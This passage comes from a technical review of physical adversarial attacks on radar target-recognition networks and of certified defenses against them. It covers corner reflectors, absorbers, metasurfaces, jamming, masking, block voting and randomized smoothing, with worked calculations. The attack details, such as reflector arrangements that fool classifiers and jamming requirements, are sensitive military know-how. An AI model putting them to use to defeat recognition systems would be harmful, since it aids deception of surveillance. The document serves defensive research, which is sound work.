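| 3 | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1 | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exact direction | Up to 99.2% |

The last result comes from testing each reflector on the image the attack optimised it for. Lemeire and colleagues point out that earlier attacks made the same assumption about direction. They don't compare their fooling rates with those of earlier attacks, because the simulations differ too much in how they model and restrict the reflectors.

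The random arrangement also kept one reflector visible from every side, so the low fooling rate shows that a bright spot alone rarely deceives this network. SAIPAS therefore differs from traditional military decoys, which use corner reflectors to return a strong echo that attracts attention or imitates a target. Such decoys don't need to exploit a weakness in a particular neural network.

However, an attacker may not need access to the target network. An arrangement optimised against A-ConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, though arrangements optimised against other networks often transferred less well.

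The certificate needed depends on how many reflectors are visible in the same image. Four reflectors may stand several metres apart on and around a vehicle, but the radar usually receives a strong echo from only one of them, so a certificate for one large enough region could cover the bright spot. With eight reflectors, at least two are visible from every direction, so the certificate would have to allow for two regions or one large region that encloses both.

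The reflector's strength in these results is assumed because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale. Lemeire and colleagues gave a reflector facing the radar half the brightness of a typical vehicle's brightest pixel. If that pixel has a grey level of 255, the reflector peaks at about 128. They suppressed sidelobes to −30 decibels, so the strongest would have a grey level of about 4. A permitted region around the bright spot would contain most of the change, but not all.

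### Absorbers and electronically controlled surfaces

Radar-absorbing material weakens an echo instead of adding one. It can change as large an area of the image as a reflector does, because weakening a bright point also weakens its sidelobes. For example, if an absorber reduces a point's amplitude to a tenth, from a grey level of 200 to 20, and the sidelobes are at −35 decibels, the strongest sidelobe falls from about 3.6 to 0.4. An absorber on a vehicle still blocks the radar's signal, so the vehicle keeps its shadow.

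An absorber on the ground in front of a tank can also dim the bright line at the base of the hull, because of the multiple bounces described earlier.

Other proposed attacks put stickers or reflective materials on the target. Lemeire and colleagues note that the physical properties of some of these materials are uncertain. Attacks have also used metasurfaces, which are engineered surfaces that don't transmit a signal of their own. An electronic circuit can change how they reflect, which lets them modify the radar's signal.

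A small metasurface can produce echoes in several places. The radar uses phase to determine position, so a surface that changes the phase of its echo over time can shift its apparent position. For a radar 5 kilometres away that flies at 100 metres per second and uses MSTAR's wavelength, a steady phase change of one cycle per second shifts the echo by about 0.8 metres, and ten cycles per second shifts it by about 8 metres, or 40 pixels. A repeating pattern of phase changes can split the echo into several copies at different distances from the surface.

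In *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Ding, Mu and colleagues designed, built and measured a time-modulated metasurface to jam radar images, not to fool a particular neural network. Their measurements show that the hardware can control the phase of a reflected wave, but do not test an attack on automatic recognition.

### Jamming a ship detector

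Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, simulate an attack that weakens a ship's echo. They optimise a pattern of grey levels and subtract it from the ship's part of the image:

x′ = x − δ ⊙ M.

Here δ is the pattern, and M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The optimisation sets the pattern's average strength to a fraction of the original brightness in that area, so that the result looks less suspicious. A patch certificate covers both weakened and brightened pixels.

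They tested the attack on 100 images of 256 by 256 pixels and compared it with three patch attacks originally made for photographs. For the score below, a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least half.

| Attack on YOLOv5 | Mean average precision | Ships missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2% | 8.7% | 0.14 |
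| DPatch | 90.4% | 6.5% | 0.05 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0% | 30.4% | 0.67 |
| Attenuation patch | 37.2% | 41.3% | 1.02 |

The attenuation patch also reduced the accuracy of five detectors that the optimisation hadn't used. But the comparison with the other patches is uneven, because Zhang and colleagues used the ships' true bounding boxes to size and position their own patch and placed the others at random. Two of those other patches were 120 pixels wide, covering 22% of the image, and still had little effect.

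Using the true boxes is somewhat realistic, since a ship's crew knows where the ship is. Producing the pattern with a transmitter would be much harder. Zhang and colleagues envision a jamming signal that combines with the ship's echoes to produce the weakened image, but they don't test one.

To cancel an echo, the jamming signal must arrive almost exactly opposite in phase to it. If the signal has the right strength but its phase is off by 60 degrees, the combined echo is as strong as the original. At MSTAR's wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, an unexpected movement of 2.6 millimetres toward the radar would cause that error. This calculation assumes a perfect copy of one echo, but a ship has many scatterers that move with the waves.

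The simulation leaves pixels outside the patch unchanged. The proposed jamming method is meant to reproduce the pattern inside the patch with a real signal, but sidelobes would spread some of that signal's energy beyond the patch, where it might also affect pixels.

The permitted region might have to be about as large as the ship. Every mask that hid the patch would then also hide most of the ship, so the visibility premise could be false even if the size premise were true. As with ObjectSeeker, a certificate for the ship wouldn't rule out false alarms elsewhere.

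### Noise and false targets

A jammer can affect much more of the image if it transmits noise instead of imitating or cancelling a particular echo. Noise has no fixed delay, so image formation spreads it across many ranges. If the radar's beam sweeps along the ground, the jammer affects only the part of the recording made while it is in the beam, which can produce a bright strip across the image. If the beam stays on the same scene throughout, as it did for MSTAR, the noise can cover the whole image.

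A mask would have to cover the entire strip of the image that jamming affects. Even a narrow strip can cross the target, and a stronger jammer can make a wider area unusable. The operator may at least notice the interference.

A jammer can instead receive the radar's signal and send back a delayed copy. Each microsecond of extra delay makes the false target appear 150 metres farther from the radar. The false target may be compact, but it can appear far from the jammer, and one jammer can send several copies. A certificate must therefore limit the number and size of the affected areas in the image, not just the number of devices on the ground.

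### How far the simulations resemble a real attack

In a late-2026 revision of the SAIPAS paper, Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has validated a physical attack on SAR recognition from start to finish in flight. A limited search in late 2026 found no measured experiment since then. The fooling rates above all come from digitally modified images.

The simulations differ in how much of the radar process they include. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) call some earlier attacks "pseudo physics" because they use a scattering model but leave out the imaging process. SAIPAS simulates both the signal and the image formation, and its reflector model is based on a method that agrees well with measurements of real corner reflectors.

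SAIPAS doesn't account for waves that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle. These waves travel farther, so their echoes could appear outside the reflector's bright spot. SAIPAS also leaves out shadows and assumes that no part of the vehicle blocks a reflector. By the shadow formula given earlier, a reflector 0.3 metres high on flat ground would cast a shadow 1.1 metres long, or about six pixels, at MSTAR's depression angle of 15 degrees.

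A real attacker would also need to estimate the radar's settings well and place each reflector precisely. A reflector at the calculated position might cover a sensor or block a moving part. If the vehicle then moved, any reflectors on the ground would be out of place.

These limitations make it hard to estimate how often a real attack would succeed. They don't necessarily make a certificate easier to obtain, because the unmodelled bounces and shadows would change more pixels outside the permitted region.

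### When one reflector dims the whole image

According to Peng and colleagues, radar systems usually scale an image to its brightest pixel at the end of processing. In the example below, the system assigns 255 to the brightest pixel and scales the others in proportion. The reflector has four times the amplitude of the vehicle's brightest point.

| | Ground | Second-brightest point on vehicle | Brightest point on vehicle | Reflector |
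|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflector | 10 | 153 | 255 | – |
| With reflector | 3 | 38 | 64 | 255 |

The reflector may cover only a few pixels, but the grey levels of the whole vehicle fall by three quarters. An absorber can raise grey levels instead. If it removed the brightest point on the vehicle, the second-brightest point would rise from 153 to 255 and the ground from 10 to 17.

Peng and colleagues' main fooling rates do not include this effect. They limited each scatterer to the brightness of the vehicle's brightest point, and cut off any combined value above the maximum instead of rescaling the image. In a separate test with one scatterer on 100 images, they let the scatterer slightly exceed this brightness limit.

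| Maximum strength relative to the vehicle's brightest point | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 45.6% |
| 0.5 decibels stronger | 69.0% |
| 1.0 decibel stronger | 76.9% |
| 1.5 decibels stronger | 79.3% |

A scatterer 1.5 decibels stronger has about 1.19 times the amplitude, so scaling would dim the other pixels to about 84% of their former levels, a modest change compared with the example above. Peng and colleagues suggest that the stronger scatterer both adds misleading features and disrupts the original ones, so dimming alone may not explain the higher fooling rate.

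The problem is worse if the system scales the brightness of a wide scene before cropping individual targets. A strong reflector anywhere in the scene can then dim every vehicle, including those whose crops don't contain the reflector and so have no patch to mask.

Ignoring the brightest 1% of pixels reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In an 88-by-88-pixel image, 1% is 77 pixels, so a single scatterer that mostly affects 50 pixels can shift the upper limit slightly but can't set it alone. Three scatterers that affect 96 pixels in total might be able to set it.

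A fixed brightness scale avoids the problem, as it does for thermal images, but it must suit targets whose brightness varies with viewing direction.

As with thermal gain control, the defender can mask the image before brightness scaling so that a reflector under the mask doesn't set the scale. In radar, however, the masking must come after image formation, so the reflector's sidelobes can still change pixels outside the mask.

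### Which changes fit the locality and size premises

Each entry in the table describes a single image with a fixed brightness scale. The entries are based on how radar images form and on published simulations, not on flight tests.

| Change | Does it fit in one small region? | What may change outside that region? |
|---|---|---|
| One reflector | Yes, if the region encloses its bright spot | Sidelobes, shadow and extra bounces |
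| Four reflectors facing different ways | Usually, because only one returns a strong echo | The same effects as for one reflector |
| Several visible scatterers | Only if they appear close together | Sidelobes of each scatterer |
| Small absorber | Yes, if it weakens one compact echo | Sidelobes of the weakened echo and multiple bounces |
| Metasurface | Only if it doesn't create separate copies | Shifted copies and their sidelobes |
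| Attenuation patch | Yes, but the region may cover most of the ship | Nothing in the simulation, but probably sidelobes in practice |
| False target from a jammer | Yes, if there is one compact copy | Sidelobes of the false target |
| Noise jamming | No, because it covers a strip or the whole image | Potentially every pixel |

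## What masking and ablation could certify on a radar image

Nobody appears to have run a patch certificate on radar images, but counting masks and votes already rules out many designs. The counts in this section are arithmetic, not experimental results, and they rest on three assumptions:

- The image is 128 by 128 pixels and has a fixed brightness scale.
- The vehicle fills a rectangle of 22 by 11 pixels, lined up with the edges of the image. At the 0.3-metre pixel spacing that Lemeire and colleagues use in their simulation, this is 6.6 by 3.3 metres, roughly a tank's hull.
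- A visible reflector changes a square of 5 by 5 pixels and nothing else.

The third assumption favours the defender because it leaves out sidelobes, shadows and extra bounces. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, 99% of a single scatterer's energy was spread over 50 pixels on average.

### Masking

With six mask positions per axis, each mask is 25 pixels wide, longer than the vehicle. One mask can hide the whole vehicle in 17% of its possible positions, and a pair of masks can in 82%. If the vehicle is exactly centred, two masks still hide about three quarters of it.

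Masks 8 pixels wide never hide more than 53% of the vehicle, but covering the image takes 31 positions per axis, or 961 masks. The certification loop in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) checks every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which here makes 961 × 962 / 2 = 462,241 masked images. PatchCleanser's undefended classifier takes 17 milliseconds per photograph. At that speed, the check would take about 2.2 hours for one radar image, though a small radar network would be faster.

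Cropping the image to 64 by 64 pixels around the vehicle reduces the work to about seven minutes. As with thermal images, the crop's position must not depend on anything the attacker can change.

| Vehicle | Image side | Side of permitted region | Mask side | Masks | Images to check | Most of the vehicle that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 × 11 | 128 | 5 | 25 | 36 | 666 | 100% |
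| 22 × 11 | 128 | 5 | 8 | 961 | 462,241 | 53% |
| 22 × 11 | 64 | 5 | 8 | 225 | 25,425 | 53% |
| 22 × 11 | 64 | 7 | 10 | 225 | 25,425 | 83% |
| 22 × 11 | 64 | 9 | 12 | 196 | 19,306 | 100% |
| 35 × 18 | 128 | 5 | 13 | 196 | 19,306 | 54% |

The rows with larger regions show that the defender has little room for error. If the defender adds a margin of two pixels on each side of the reflector's spot, two masks can hide the entire vehicle. The last row uses the size of a T-72 on MSTAR's finer grid of about 0.2 metres. The result there looks much better if the reflector's spot still fits into 5 by 5 pixels.

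These counts are for one visible reflector. For K patches, Xiang and colleagues require correct predictions under every combination of 2K masks, so two visible reflectors need combinations of up to four masks. The 961 masks give about 35 billion combinations, which would take 19 years to check at the same speed. The 225 masks on the cropped image give 106 million, which would take three weeks. Four masks together can hide more than 80% of the vehicle in that image.

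Certifying a received image, which may already contain a reflector, is also slow. Even in its simplest case, the MRCert defense of Zhou and colleagues has to test sets of three masks, which takes about nine hours with 225 masks and a month with 961.

Choosing a value for the masked pixels is also difficult. Zero means no echo, so a zero-filled mask looks like a radar shadow. At MSTAR's depression angle of 15 degrees, a mask 25 pixels (7.5 metres) long matches the shadow of an object 2 metres high. That is slightly lower than a T-72, so the classifier could mistake the mask for a second tank's shadow. Smaller masks can cut false notches into the outline of the real shadow.

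Levine and Feizi use a separate code for hidden pixels, which would let the classifier distinguish them from real pixel values. Filling the hidden pixels with a fixed pattern of artificial speckle would look more natural, but the classifier might then mistake a covered part of the vehicle for open ground.

### Voting over blocks

In block ablation, the classifier has to name the vehicle from one small square at a time. A 128-by-128 image has 16,384 blocks of any given side b. At most

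(b + 21)(b + 10)

of them touch the vehicle, and one reflector touches at most (b + 4)². For b = 10, 620 blocks touch the vehicle and the reflector can change 196 votes, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 392.

A certificate against one reflector is therefore possible in principle, even if every block without any part of the vehicle abstains. But if the misclassified blocks are all assigned to the same wrong vehicle, the certificate requires at least 507 of the 620 blocks (82%) to be classified correctly.

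That is hard to achieve, because many of these blocks show only a corner of the vehicle. Only 368 of them contain at least 25 of its 242 pixels. Even if all 368 vote correctly and the others abstain, the lead of 368 votes is too small. Checking each reflector position separately, as Metzen and Yatsura do, doesn't help if the reflector is in the middle of the vehicle. It then touches 196 of the 368 blocks, and the votes it may have changed outnumber the remaining 172. Blocks 8, 12 or 16 pixels wide also fall short by this standard.

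A classifier might need fewer pixels if it recognises the vehicle by its bright points. With b = 10, each pixel appears in exactly 100 blocks, so one distinctive point can contribute at most 100 votes. The vehicle would therefore need at least four such points, spaced so that few blocks contain two of them. These points would also have to be distinctive without the rest of the vehicle in view, but much of the information may be in their arrangement.

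Larger vehicles are easier to certify because they touch more blocks, while the required lead stays at 392 if the spot doesn't grow. A T-72 of 35 by 18 pixels touches 1,188 blocks of side 10. In ATRNet-STAR, the newer collection of civilian vehicles, Shaya gives a median bounding box of 45 by 45 pixels. Up to 2,916 blocks touch a box of that size, although the vehicle may not fill it. Even the 25-pixel masks might be usable here, since two of them can hide only about 60% of the box.

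Several reflectors quickly use up the available votes on the smaller vehicle.

| Reflectors visible at once | Required lead for blocks of side b | Largest b for which the vehicle's votes could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 2(b + 4)² | 22 |
| 2 | More than 4(b + 4)² | 6 |
| 3 | More than 6(b + 4)² | 3 |
| 4 | More than 8(b + 4)² | 1 |

This table counts a block twice if it touches two reflectors, which overstates the damage when the reflectors are close together. If four reflectors stand at the corners of the vehicle, they touch 560 different blocks of side 10, not 784. The required lead is still more than 1,120, but only 620 blocks touch the vehicle. For this arrangement, the corrected count again rules out every block size larger than one pixel.

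Blocks up to 4 pixels wide could work if the four spots fit side by side in one 10-by-10-pixel square. But the attacker chooses the arrangement, so a certificate against four separate reflectors has to assume the worst case.

Four corner reflectors facing different ways usually produce only one bright spot. The row for one reflector then applies, if the echoes from the other three are weak enough to ignore. In the eight-reflector version of that attack, at least two reflectors are visible, which limits the blocks to 6 pixels, or 1.8 metres.

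Columns are no better. A column 4 pixels wide contains 512 pixels. The correct class must lead by more than 16 votes. If the vehicle lies across the image, 25 columns touch it, but each contains at most 44 of its pixels. If the vehicle points up and down, a column can contain 88 of its pixels, but only 14 columns touch it, so the vote can't succeed without votes from columns that contain only background.

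### Certificates won by the background

The background can supply that help too easily. With blocks of side 10, 15,764 blocks contain no part of the vehicle. If the correct label leads among them by 2.5% of their number, it has the 393-vote margin it needs without any votes from blocks that show the vehicle. A lead of 10% would be enough even against four separate reflectors.

MSTAR's clutter might well supply such a lead. Shaya also trained a small network from scratch on MSTAR images with all but an 8-pixel frame set to zero. It identified 39.9% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy for his larger network hardly changed when he widened the hidden square from 64 to 96 pixels, and he concludes that the information is spread through the clutter. A classifier given one 10-pixel block has much less information than one given the whole frame, but it only needs to choose the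 correct class slightly more often than any single wrong class.

As with masking, such a certificate would be valid but of little use to an operator, because a different field could change the outcome of the vote without any attack.

For masking, the risk may be greatest if the classifier trains only on masked images, as in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

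Repeating the certification with the vehicle hidden would expose the problem in either defense. In block voting, counting votes only from a fixed window around the vehicle would reduce the problem, and a stricter threshold for abstaining might too. The window should include the shadow. If the shadow adds a 22-by-20-pixel rectangle behind the vehicle, the number of useful blocks doubles from 620 to 1,240.

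### Scattered pixels

Randomized ablation allows for an attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the image, so its guarantee is the same whether four reflectors stand together or apart. If each reflector alters a spot of 25 pixels, the four alter 100 of the image's 16,384 pixels. By Levine and Feizi's formula, the defense can then keep at most 112 pixels in each sample, because with 113 the chance of including an altered pixel exceeds one half. On average, fewer than two of those 112 pixels lie on the vehicle.

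Even at this limit, the correct label would need 99.7% of the vote. No classifier is likely to distinguish a T-72 from another tank that reliably using two of the tank's pixels.

Certifying against one reflector, which alters 25 pixels, is less hopeless. If the correct label wins just over 90% of the vote, the defense can keep 331 pixels, about five of them on the vehicle. But the best median certificate in Levine and Feizi's experiments, on ImageNet photographs, covered only 16 altered pixels. Cropping doesn't help much, because it increases both the vehicle's share of the image and the altered share.

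### Sidelobes and proofs for a region plus a remainder

Strictly, a reflector's sidelobes invalidate all the certificates above, and a region large enough to contain them would leave nothing to classify.

A better approach is to let the attacker change the region arbitrarily and the rest of the image slightly, up to a stated limit. Lemeire and colleagues suppress sidelobes to −30 decibels along both axes. If their reflector peaks at a grey level of 128, the sidelobes change pixels by at most 4.05 levels in a cross 5 pixels wide, and by about 0.1 levels elsewhere. The usual measure of total change is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the 1,230 pixels in the cross contribute at most √1,230 × 4.05 / 255 ≈ 0.56, and the other pixels add little. MSTAR's window suppresses sidelobes to −35 decibels, which lowers the limit to about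 0.31.

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, can certify a classifier against changes of this kind. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability p, no change with an L2 norm below

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a remainder of 0.56 requires p to be about 98.7%. This is demanding because the noise amounts to 64 grey levels, while open ground may have a grey level of only 10.

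Separate certificates for the region and the remainder aren't enough, because a prediction might hold against the bright spot alone and the sidelobes alone but change when both are present. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) constructs a case in which a model can resist either of two kinds of change, but no model can resist mixtures of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) uses randomized smoothing for several limits at once, but its guarantee covers a change that stays within one limit or another, not the sum of two changes.

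*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that are limited in both the number of pixels they change and the total strength of the changes. The defense selects pixels at random and adds noise only to those. Its guarantee would suit a reflector without sidelobes, but it doesn't allow for small changes everywhere else in the image. The defense also loses its advantage for large spots, because the proof can use only the samples in which every changed pixel was selected. For 25 changed pixels, that happens more than half the time only if the defense selects at least 97.3% of the image.

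Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the closest published proof to what radar needs in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They certify a safety filter that reads a text and an image together. The attacker may replace a limited number of words and also change the image within an L2 limit. The defense randomizes both parts, and the proof finds the worst combination of the two changes. Delattre and colleagues also show that separate certificates for the two parts don't combine into a joint one.

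In their setting, the defender knows in advance which part of the input is text, but a reflector's spot can be anywhere in the image, so the proof would need to cover every position. Searches in late 2026 found no published proof that covers both an arbitrary change in an unknown region and a small change elsewhere.

However, PatchCleanser's argument seems to extend fairly easily to this case if we use a classifier that has its own certificate against small changes. The condition on the clean image becomes stricter. For every pair of masks, the classifier must return the true label y for every image within an L2 distance ρ of the masked image, where ρ is the limit on the remainder.

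Now let x′ be the attacked image and m\* a mask that covers the reflector's spot. The images x′ ⊙ m\* and x ⊙ m\* now differ, but by at most ρ, and adding another mask can't increase the difference. Every prediction with m\* applied is therefore still y. The three steps of the original proof use only this fact, so the defense still returns y. This differs from combining two separate certificates because the classifier must resist the remainder on each masked image.

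The main obstacle is computing time. With 225 masks, applied singly and in pairs, and 10,000 noisy copies of each masked image, certifying one image takes 254 million predictions, or about 50 days at 17 milliseconds each. The result would also hold only with high probability, and the defender would have to allow for sampling errors across all the masked images. A network with a proven limit on how fast its output can change with its input would avoid the sampling.

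Voting can use the same idea at a lower noise level. A 10-pixel block that doesn't touch the reflector's spot can cross only one arm of the sidelobes, and that arm noticeably changes at most 50 of the block's pixels. This reduces the remainder in one block from 0.56 to about 0.11. With σ = 0.1, a block's vote is safe if its label appears in about 87% of the noisy copies. The defender would have to treat every block whose vote fails this test as if the reflector had touched it, which makes the required lead even harder to reach.

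### Certificates stated in terms of reflectors

A certificate could also limit the reflectors instead of the pixels they change. For example, it might cover "one reflector anywhere in the scene, no stronger than half the brightest point on the vehicle". The attributed scattering center model calculates a reflector's whole response, so the threat model would include the sidelobes.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a precedent for certifying physical parameters in this way, a version of randomized smoothing that certifies a classifier over a range of image rotations or shifts. A version for the number, position and strength of scatterers is conceivable, but it is unclear whether anyone has tried to prove one.

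One simple design would add noise to the radar image while it still contains phase. Echoes add linearly at that stage, so a reflector adds a fixed pattern whose L2 norm depends mainly on the reflector's strength and hardly on its position. A pattern with as much energy as a 2-by-2 block of pixels at grey level 128 has a norm of about 1.0. With σ = 0.5, ordinary randomized smoothing would certify the label against such a reflector, including all its sidelobes, if the correct label appeared in at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. But noise at this level is half as strong as the vehicle's brightest point and would hide most of its other points.

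The defender could instead calculate the image for every reflector on a fine grid. A grid of 16,384 positions, 16 strengths and 16 phases gives 4.2 million images, which take about 20 hours to classify. A second reflector raises the number to nearly nine trillion. The defender would also have to prove that the classification doesn't change between grid points, which again requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

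Either design would depend on the scattering model. A certificate over scatterers covers only what the model can produce, so it might not cover a radar signal that bounces between the reflector and the hull.

### Hiding parts of the recording

A defense could also hide part of the radar's raw echoes, such as those from part of the flight path or part of the frequency band. A limited search in late 2026 found no published certificate based on this kind of masking. The nearest work, Goodwin's *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), describes training a classifier on simulated radar images with adversarial changes to the target's echoes before image formation. The training made the classifier more robust but came with no proof of robustness.

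Dropping the data from part of the flight path wouldn't remove a corner reflector. The reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of viewing direction, while one MSTAR image uses only 2.9 degrees. It also responds across the whole frequency band, so every part of the recording contains its echo. In a vote over parts of the recording, the reflector could therefore influence every vote.

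The same vote could work against a jammer that transmits only briefly. The defender could divide the flight path into ten equal parts, form an image from each and classify the images separately. A burst lasting a tenth of the recording can affect at most two parts, so the correct label needs a lead of more than four votes, for instance eight to two. However, each image would have a cross-range resolution of about 3 metres instead of 0.3. A vehicle 6.6 metres long would span only about two resolution cells in that direction, which is probably too coarse to tell one tank from another. Dividing the frequency band to exclude a narrowband jammer would coarsen the range resolution in the same way.

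Images from separate flights keep their full resolution. If the radar imaged a parked vehicle from 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, a single corner reflector would return a strong echo in at most four of the images. To be certified, the correct label would need to lead by more than eight votes, such as eleven to one. The certificate would allow the reflector to change those four images in any way. But it would again need a bound on the small changes from the reflector's weaker echoes in the other eight, and four reflectors facing different ways would affect all 12.

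## Defenses that have been tested on radar recognition

Of the defenses tested on attacked radar images, only randomized smoothing can support a certificate, and its one known radar test reported accuracy under attack rather than a certificate. The other defenses retrain the network, vote over synthesized views of the vehicle, or raise an alarm when the network's prediction seems uncertain. Most of them did well in their own tests, but those results are much weaker evidence if the attacker in the test didn't know about the defense.

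### How noise gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula used earlier for the method's certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the winning label.

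The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. An attack that adds a pattern δ moves the whole cloud by the length of δ, its L2 norm, without changing the cloud's shape. The defender knows what share p of the original cloud gets the winning label, but not where in the cloud the label changes. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies directly in the path of the attack, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and every image beyond it gets another label. After the attack, the winning label's probability is then

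Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No larger radius is possible without knowing more about the classifier. The formula is also not very pessimistic in practice. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they changed the answer for 17% of photographs within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice the radius.

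The radius limits the total change, wherever in the image it occurs. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a total change of 1 can turn one black pixel white, or shift all 16,384 pixels of a 128-by-128 image by about two grey levels out of 255. A patch certificate doesn't cover the whole-image shift, but it does cover turning an entire 5-by-5 spot from black to white, a total change of √25 = 5. Even with p = 99.9%, smoothing would need noise of σ ≈ 1.6 to cover that spot, which is larger than the whole brightness range.

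The proof holds for any classifier, but a classifier trained without noisy images often fails to recognise them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs with the same noise they used for voting. They obtained the following results on ImageNet.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
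| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

They estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Using fewer copies limits the radius, even if they all get the same label. At this level of confidence, 100 copies with the same label show only that p is at least 93.3%, so the radius can't exceed 1.5σ. Showing that p is at least 99.9% takes about 6,900 copies, all with the same label.

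Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that a smoothed classifier can give an attacked image a wrong label with a large certified radius, even though the certificate remains formally valid.

### Smoothing on MSTAR

Brignac and colleagues tested smoothing on MSTAR with 100 noisy copies of each image. They compared it with their own method, semantic smoothing, which combines predictions on synthesized views of the vehicle by vote. The table shows accuracy in percent. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard attack that changes every pixel in repeated small steps, here by at most 0.005 in total.

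| Attack | No defense | Noise 0.002 | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | One view | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 28.91 | 20.00 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
| One scatterer on the vehicle | 59.19 | 62.91 | 14.18 | 17.36 | 82.45 | 90.90 |
| Two scatterers | 33.54 | 33.82 | 9.09 | 16.55 | 80.18 | 88.00 |
| Three scatterers | 30.51 | 27.64 | 7.09 | 16.18 | 75.27 | 85.63 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 20.55 | 82.36 | 94.18 |

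The paper doesn't state the pixel scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, noise of 0.002 is about half a grey level, so the noisy copies are almost identical to the original and voting over them achieves very little. Under a simple one-step attack, accuracy was 63.45% with one noisy copy and 62.91% with ten.

Noise of 0.02, about five grey levels, reduced clean accuracy to 20%. This may be due more to the classifier than to radar images, since Brignac and colleagues call it "pretrained" and don't mention any training with noise. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, eight MSTAR networks performed much better with noise of 0.01. After a weak pixel attack followed by this noise, they classified 76% of the images correctly on average, although the test included only images they had classified correctly before the attack. A fair test of smoothing on radar would require retraining the classifier for each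 noise level.

The rise in clean accuracy from 90.00% to 99.45% is also hard to explain, because half a grey level of noise shouldn't correct more than 90% of a classifier's errors. The two figures may not be directly comparable. The paper describes a test set of 500 images, but no whole number of images out of 500 gives 99.45%. That figure matches 547 out of 550, while the undefended results under attack all match whole numbers of images out of 495, which is 90% of 550. Perhaps the undefended classifier was scored under attack only on images it had originally classified correctly.

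### The gap between the radius and a reflector

Brignac and colleagues report no certified radius, but the formula can be used to estimate one. With noise of 0.02 and a winning probability of 99.9%, the radius would be 0.02 × 3.09 ≈ 0.06. With only 100 votes, it could be at most 0.03. A reflector that brightens one pixel by half the brightness range changes the image by 0.5, about eight times the larger radius.

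A real reflector's spot covers more than one pixel. The simulated scatterers of Peng and colleagues changed an 88-by-88 image by 2.87 on average, about 46 times the radius. To certify against a change of that size with p = 99.9%, the defender would need noise of about 0.93, almost the whole brightness range. Smoothing with noise of 1.00 certified 12% of photographs at a radius of 3.0. At a radius of 0.5, smoothing certified 49% of photographs, so a change of that size looks more manageable. But a T-72 fills only about 4% of an MSTAR image, so a radar classifier may tolerate less noise than a photograph classifier.

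Enlarging the image probably wouldn't help. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. But when Peng and colleagues enlarged their images from 88 to 224 pixels on a side, the average change caused by one scatterer also grew, from 2.87 to 6.98.

Outside the certified radius, an attacker could optimise the scatterers over many noisy copies so that most of the copies get the same wrong label. An attacker could also aim for a nearly even vote, which would often make the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstain. Brignac and colleagues designed every attack against the undefended classifier and left adapted attacks to future work.

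### Voting over synthesized views

Semantic smoothing uses a generative model to produce radar images of the same vehicle from other directions. The model uses the known viewing angles to convert the received image into a three-dimensional array of features. It then renders these features from a randomly chosen direction, and a diffusion model turns the result into a new radar image. The defense repeats this for other random directions, classifies each generated image and takes a vote.

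Ten views raised accuracy against one scatterer from 59.19% to 90.90%. A single view gave 82.45%, so most of the improvement came from regenerating the image and the rest from voting. Brignac and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't consistently reproduce the attack, because the attack doesn't fit what the generator has learned about radar images. If so, the defense resembles restoring a thermal image with a diffusion model and has the same weakness.

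The vote has no certificate. In Gaussian smoothing, the defender chooses the noise independently of the attack, and the proof bounds how far the attack can shift the vote. Here the generator receives the attacked image, so one scatterer can influence all ten views, and no one has proved a limit on that influence.

An attacker who knows the defense could search for scatterers that make the generator produce the wrong vehicle from most directions. Choosing the directions at random makes this search harder, but the attacker could average over many directions. Robustness is therefore at most 90.90% and may be much lower.

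### Training on simulated scatterers

In earlier work on adversarial training, Peng and colleagues (2022) added three simulated scatterers to every training image and adjusted them during training to mislead A-ConvNet. They compared this with training on PGD examples, in which each pixel could change by up to 4 grey levels.

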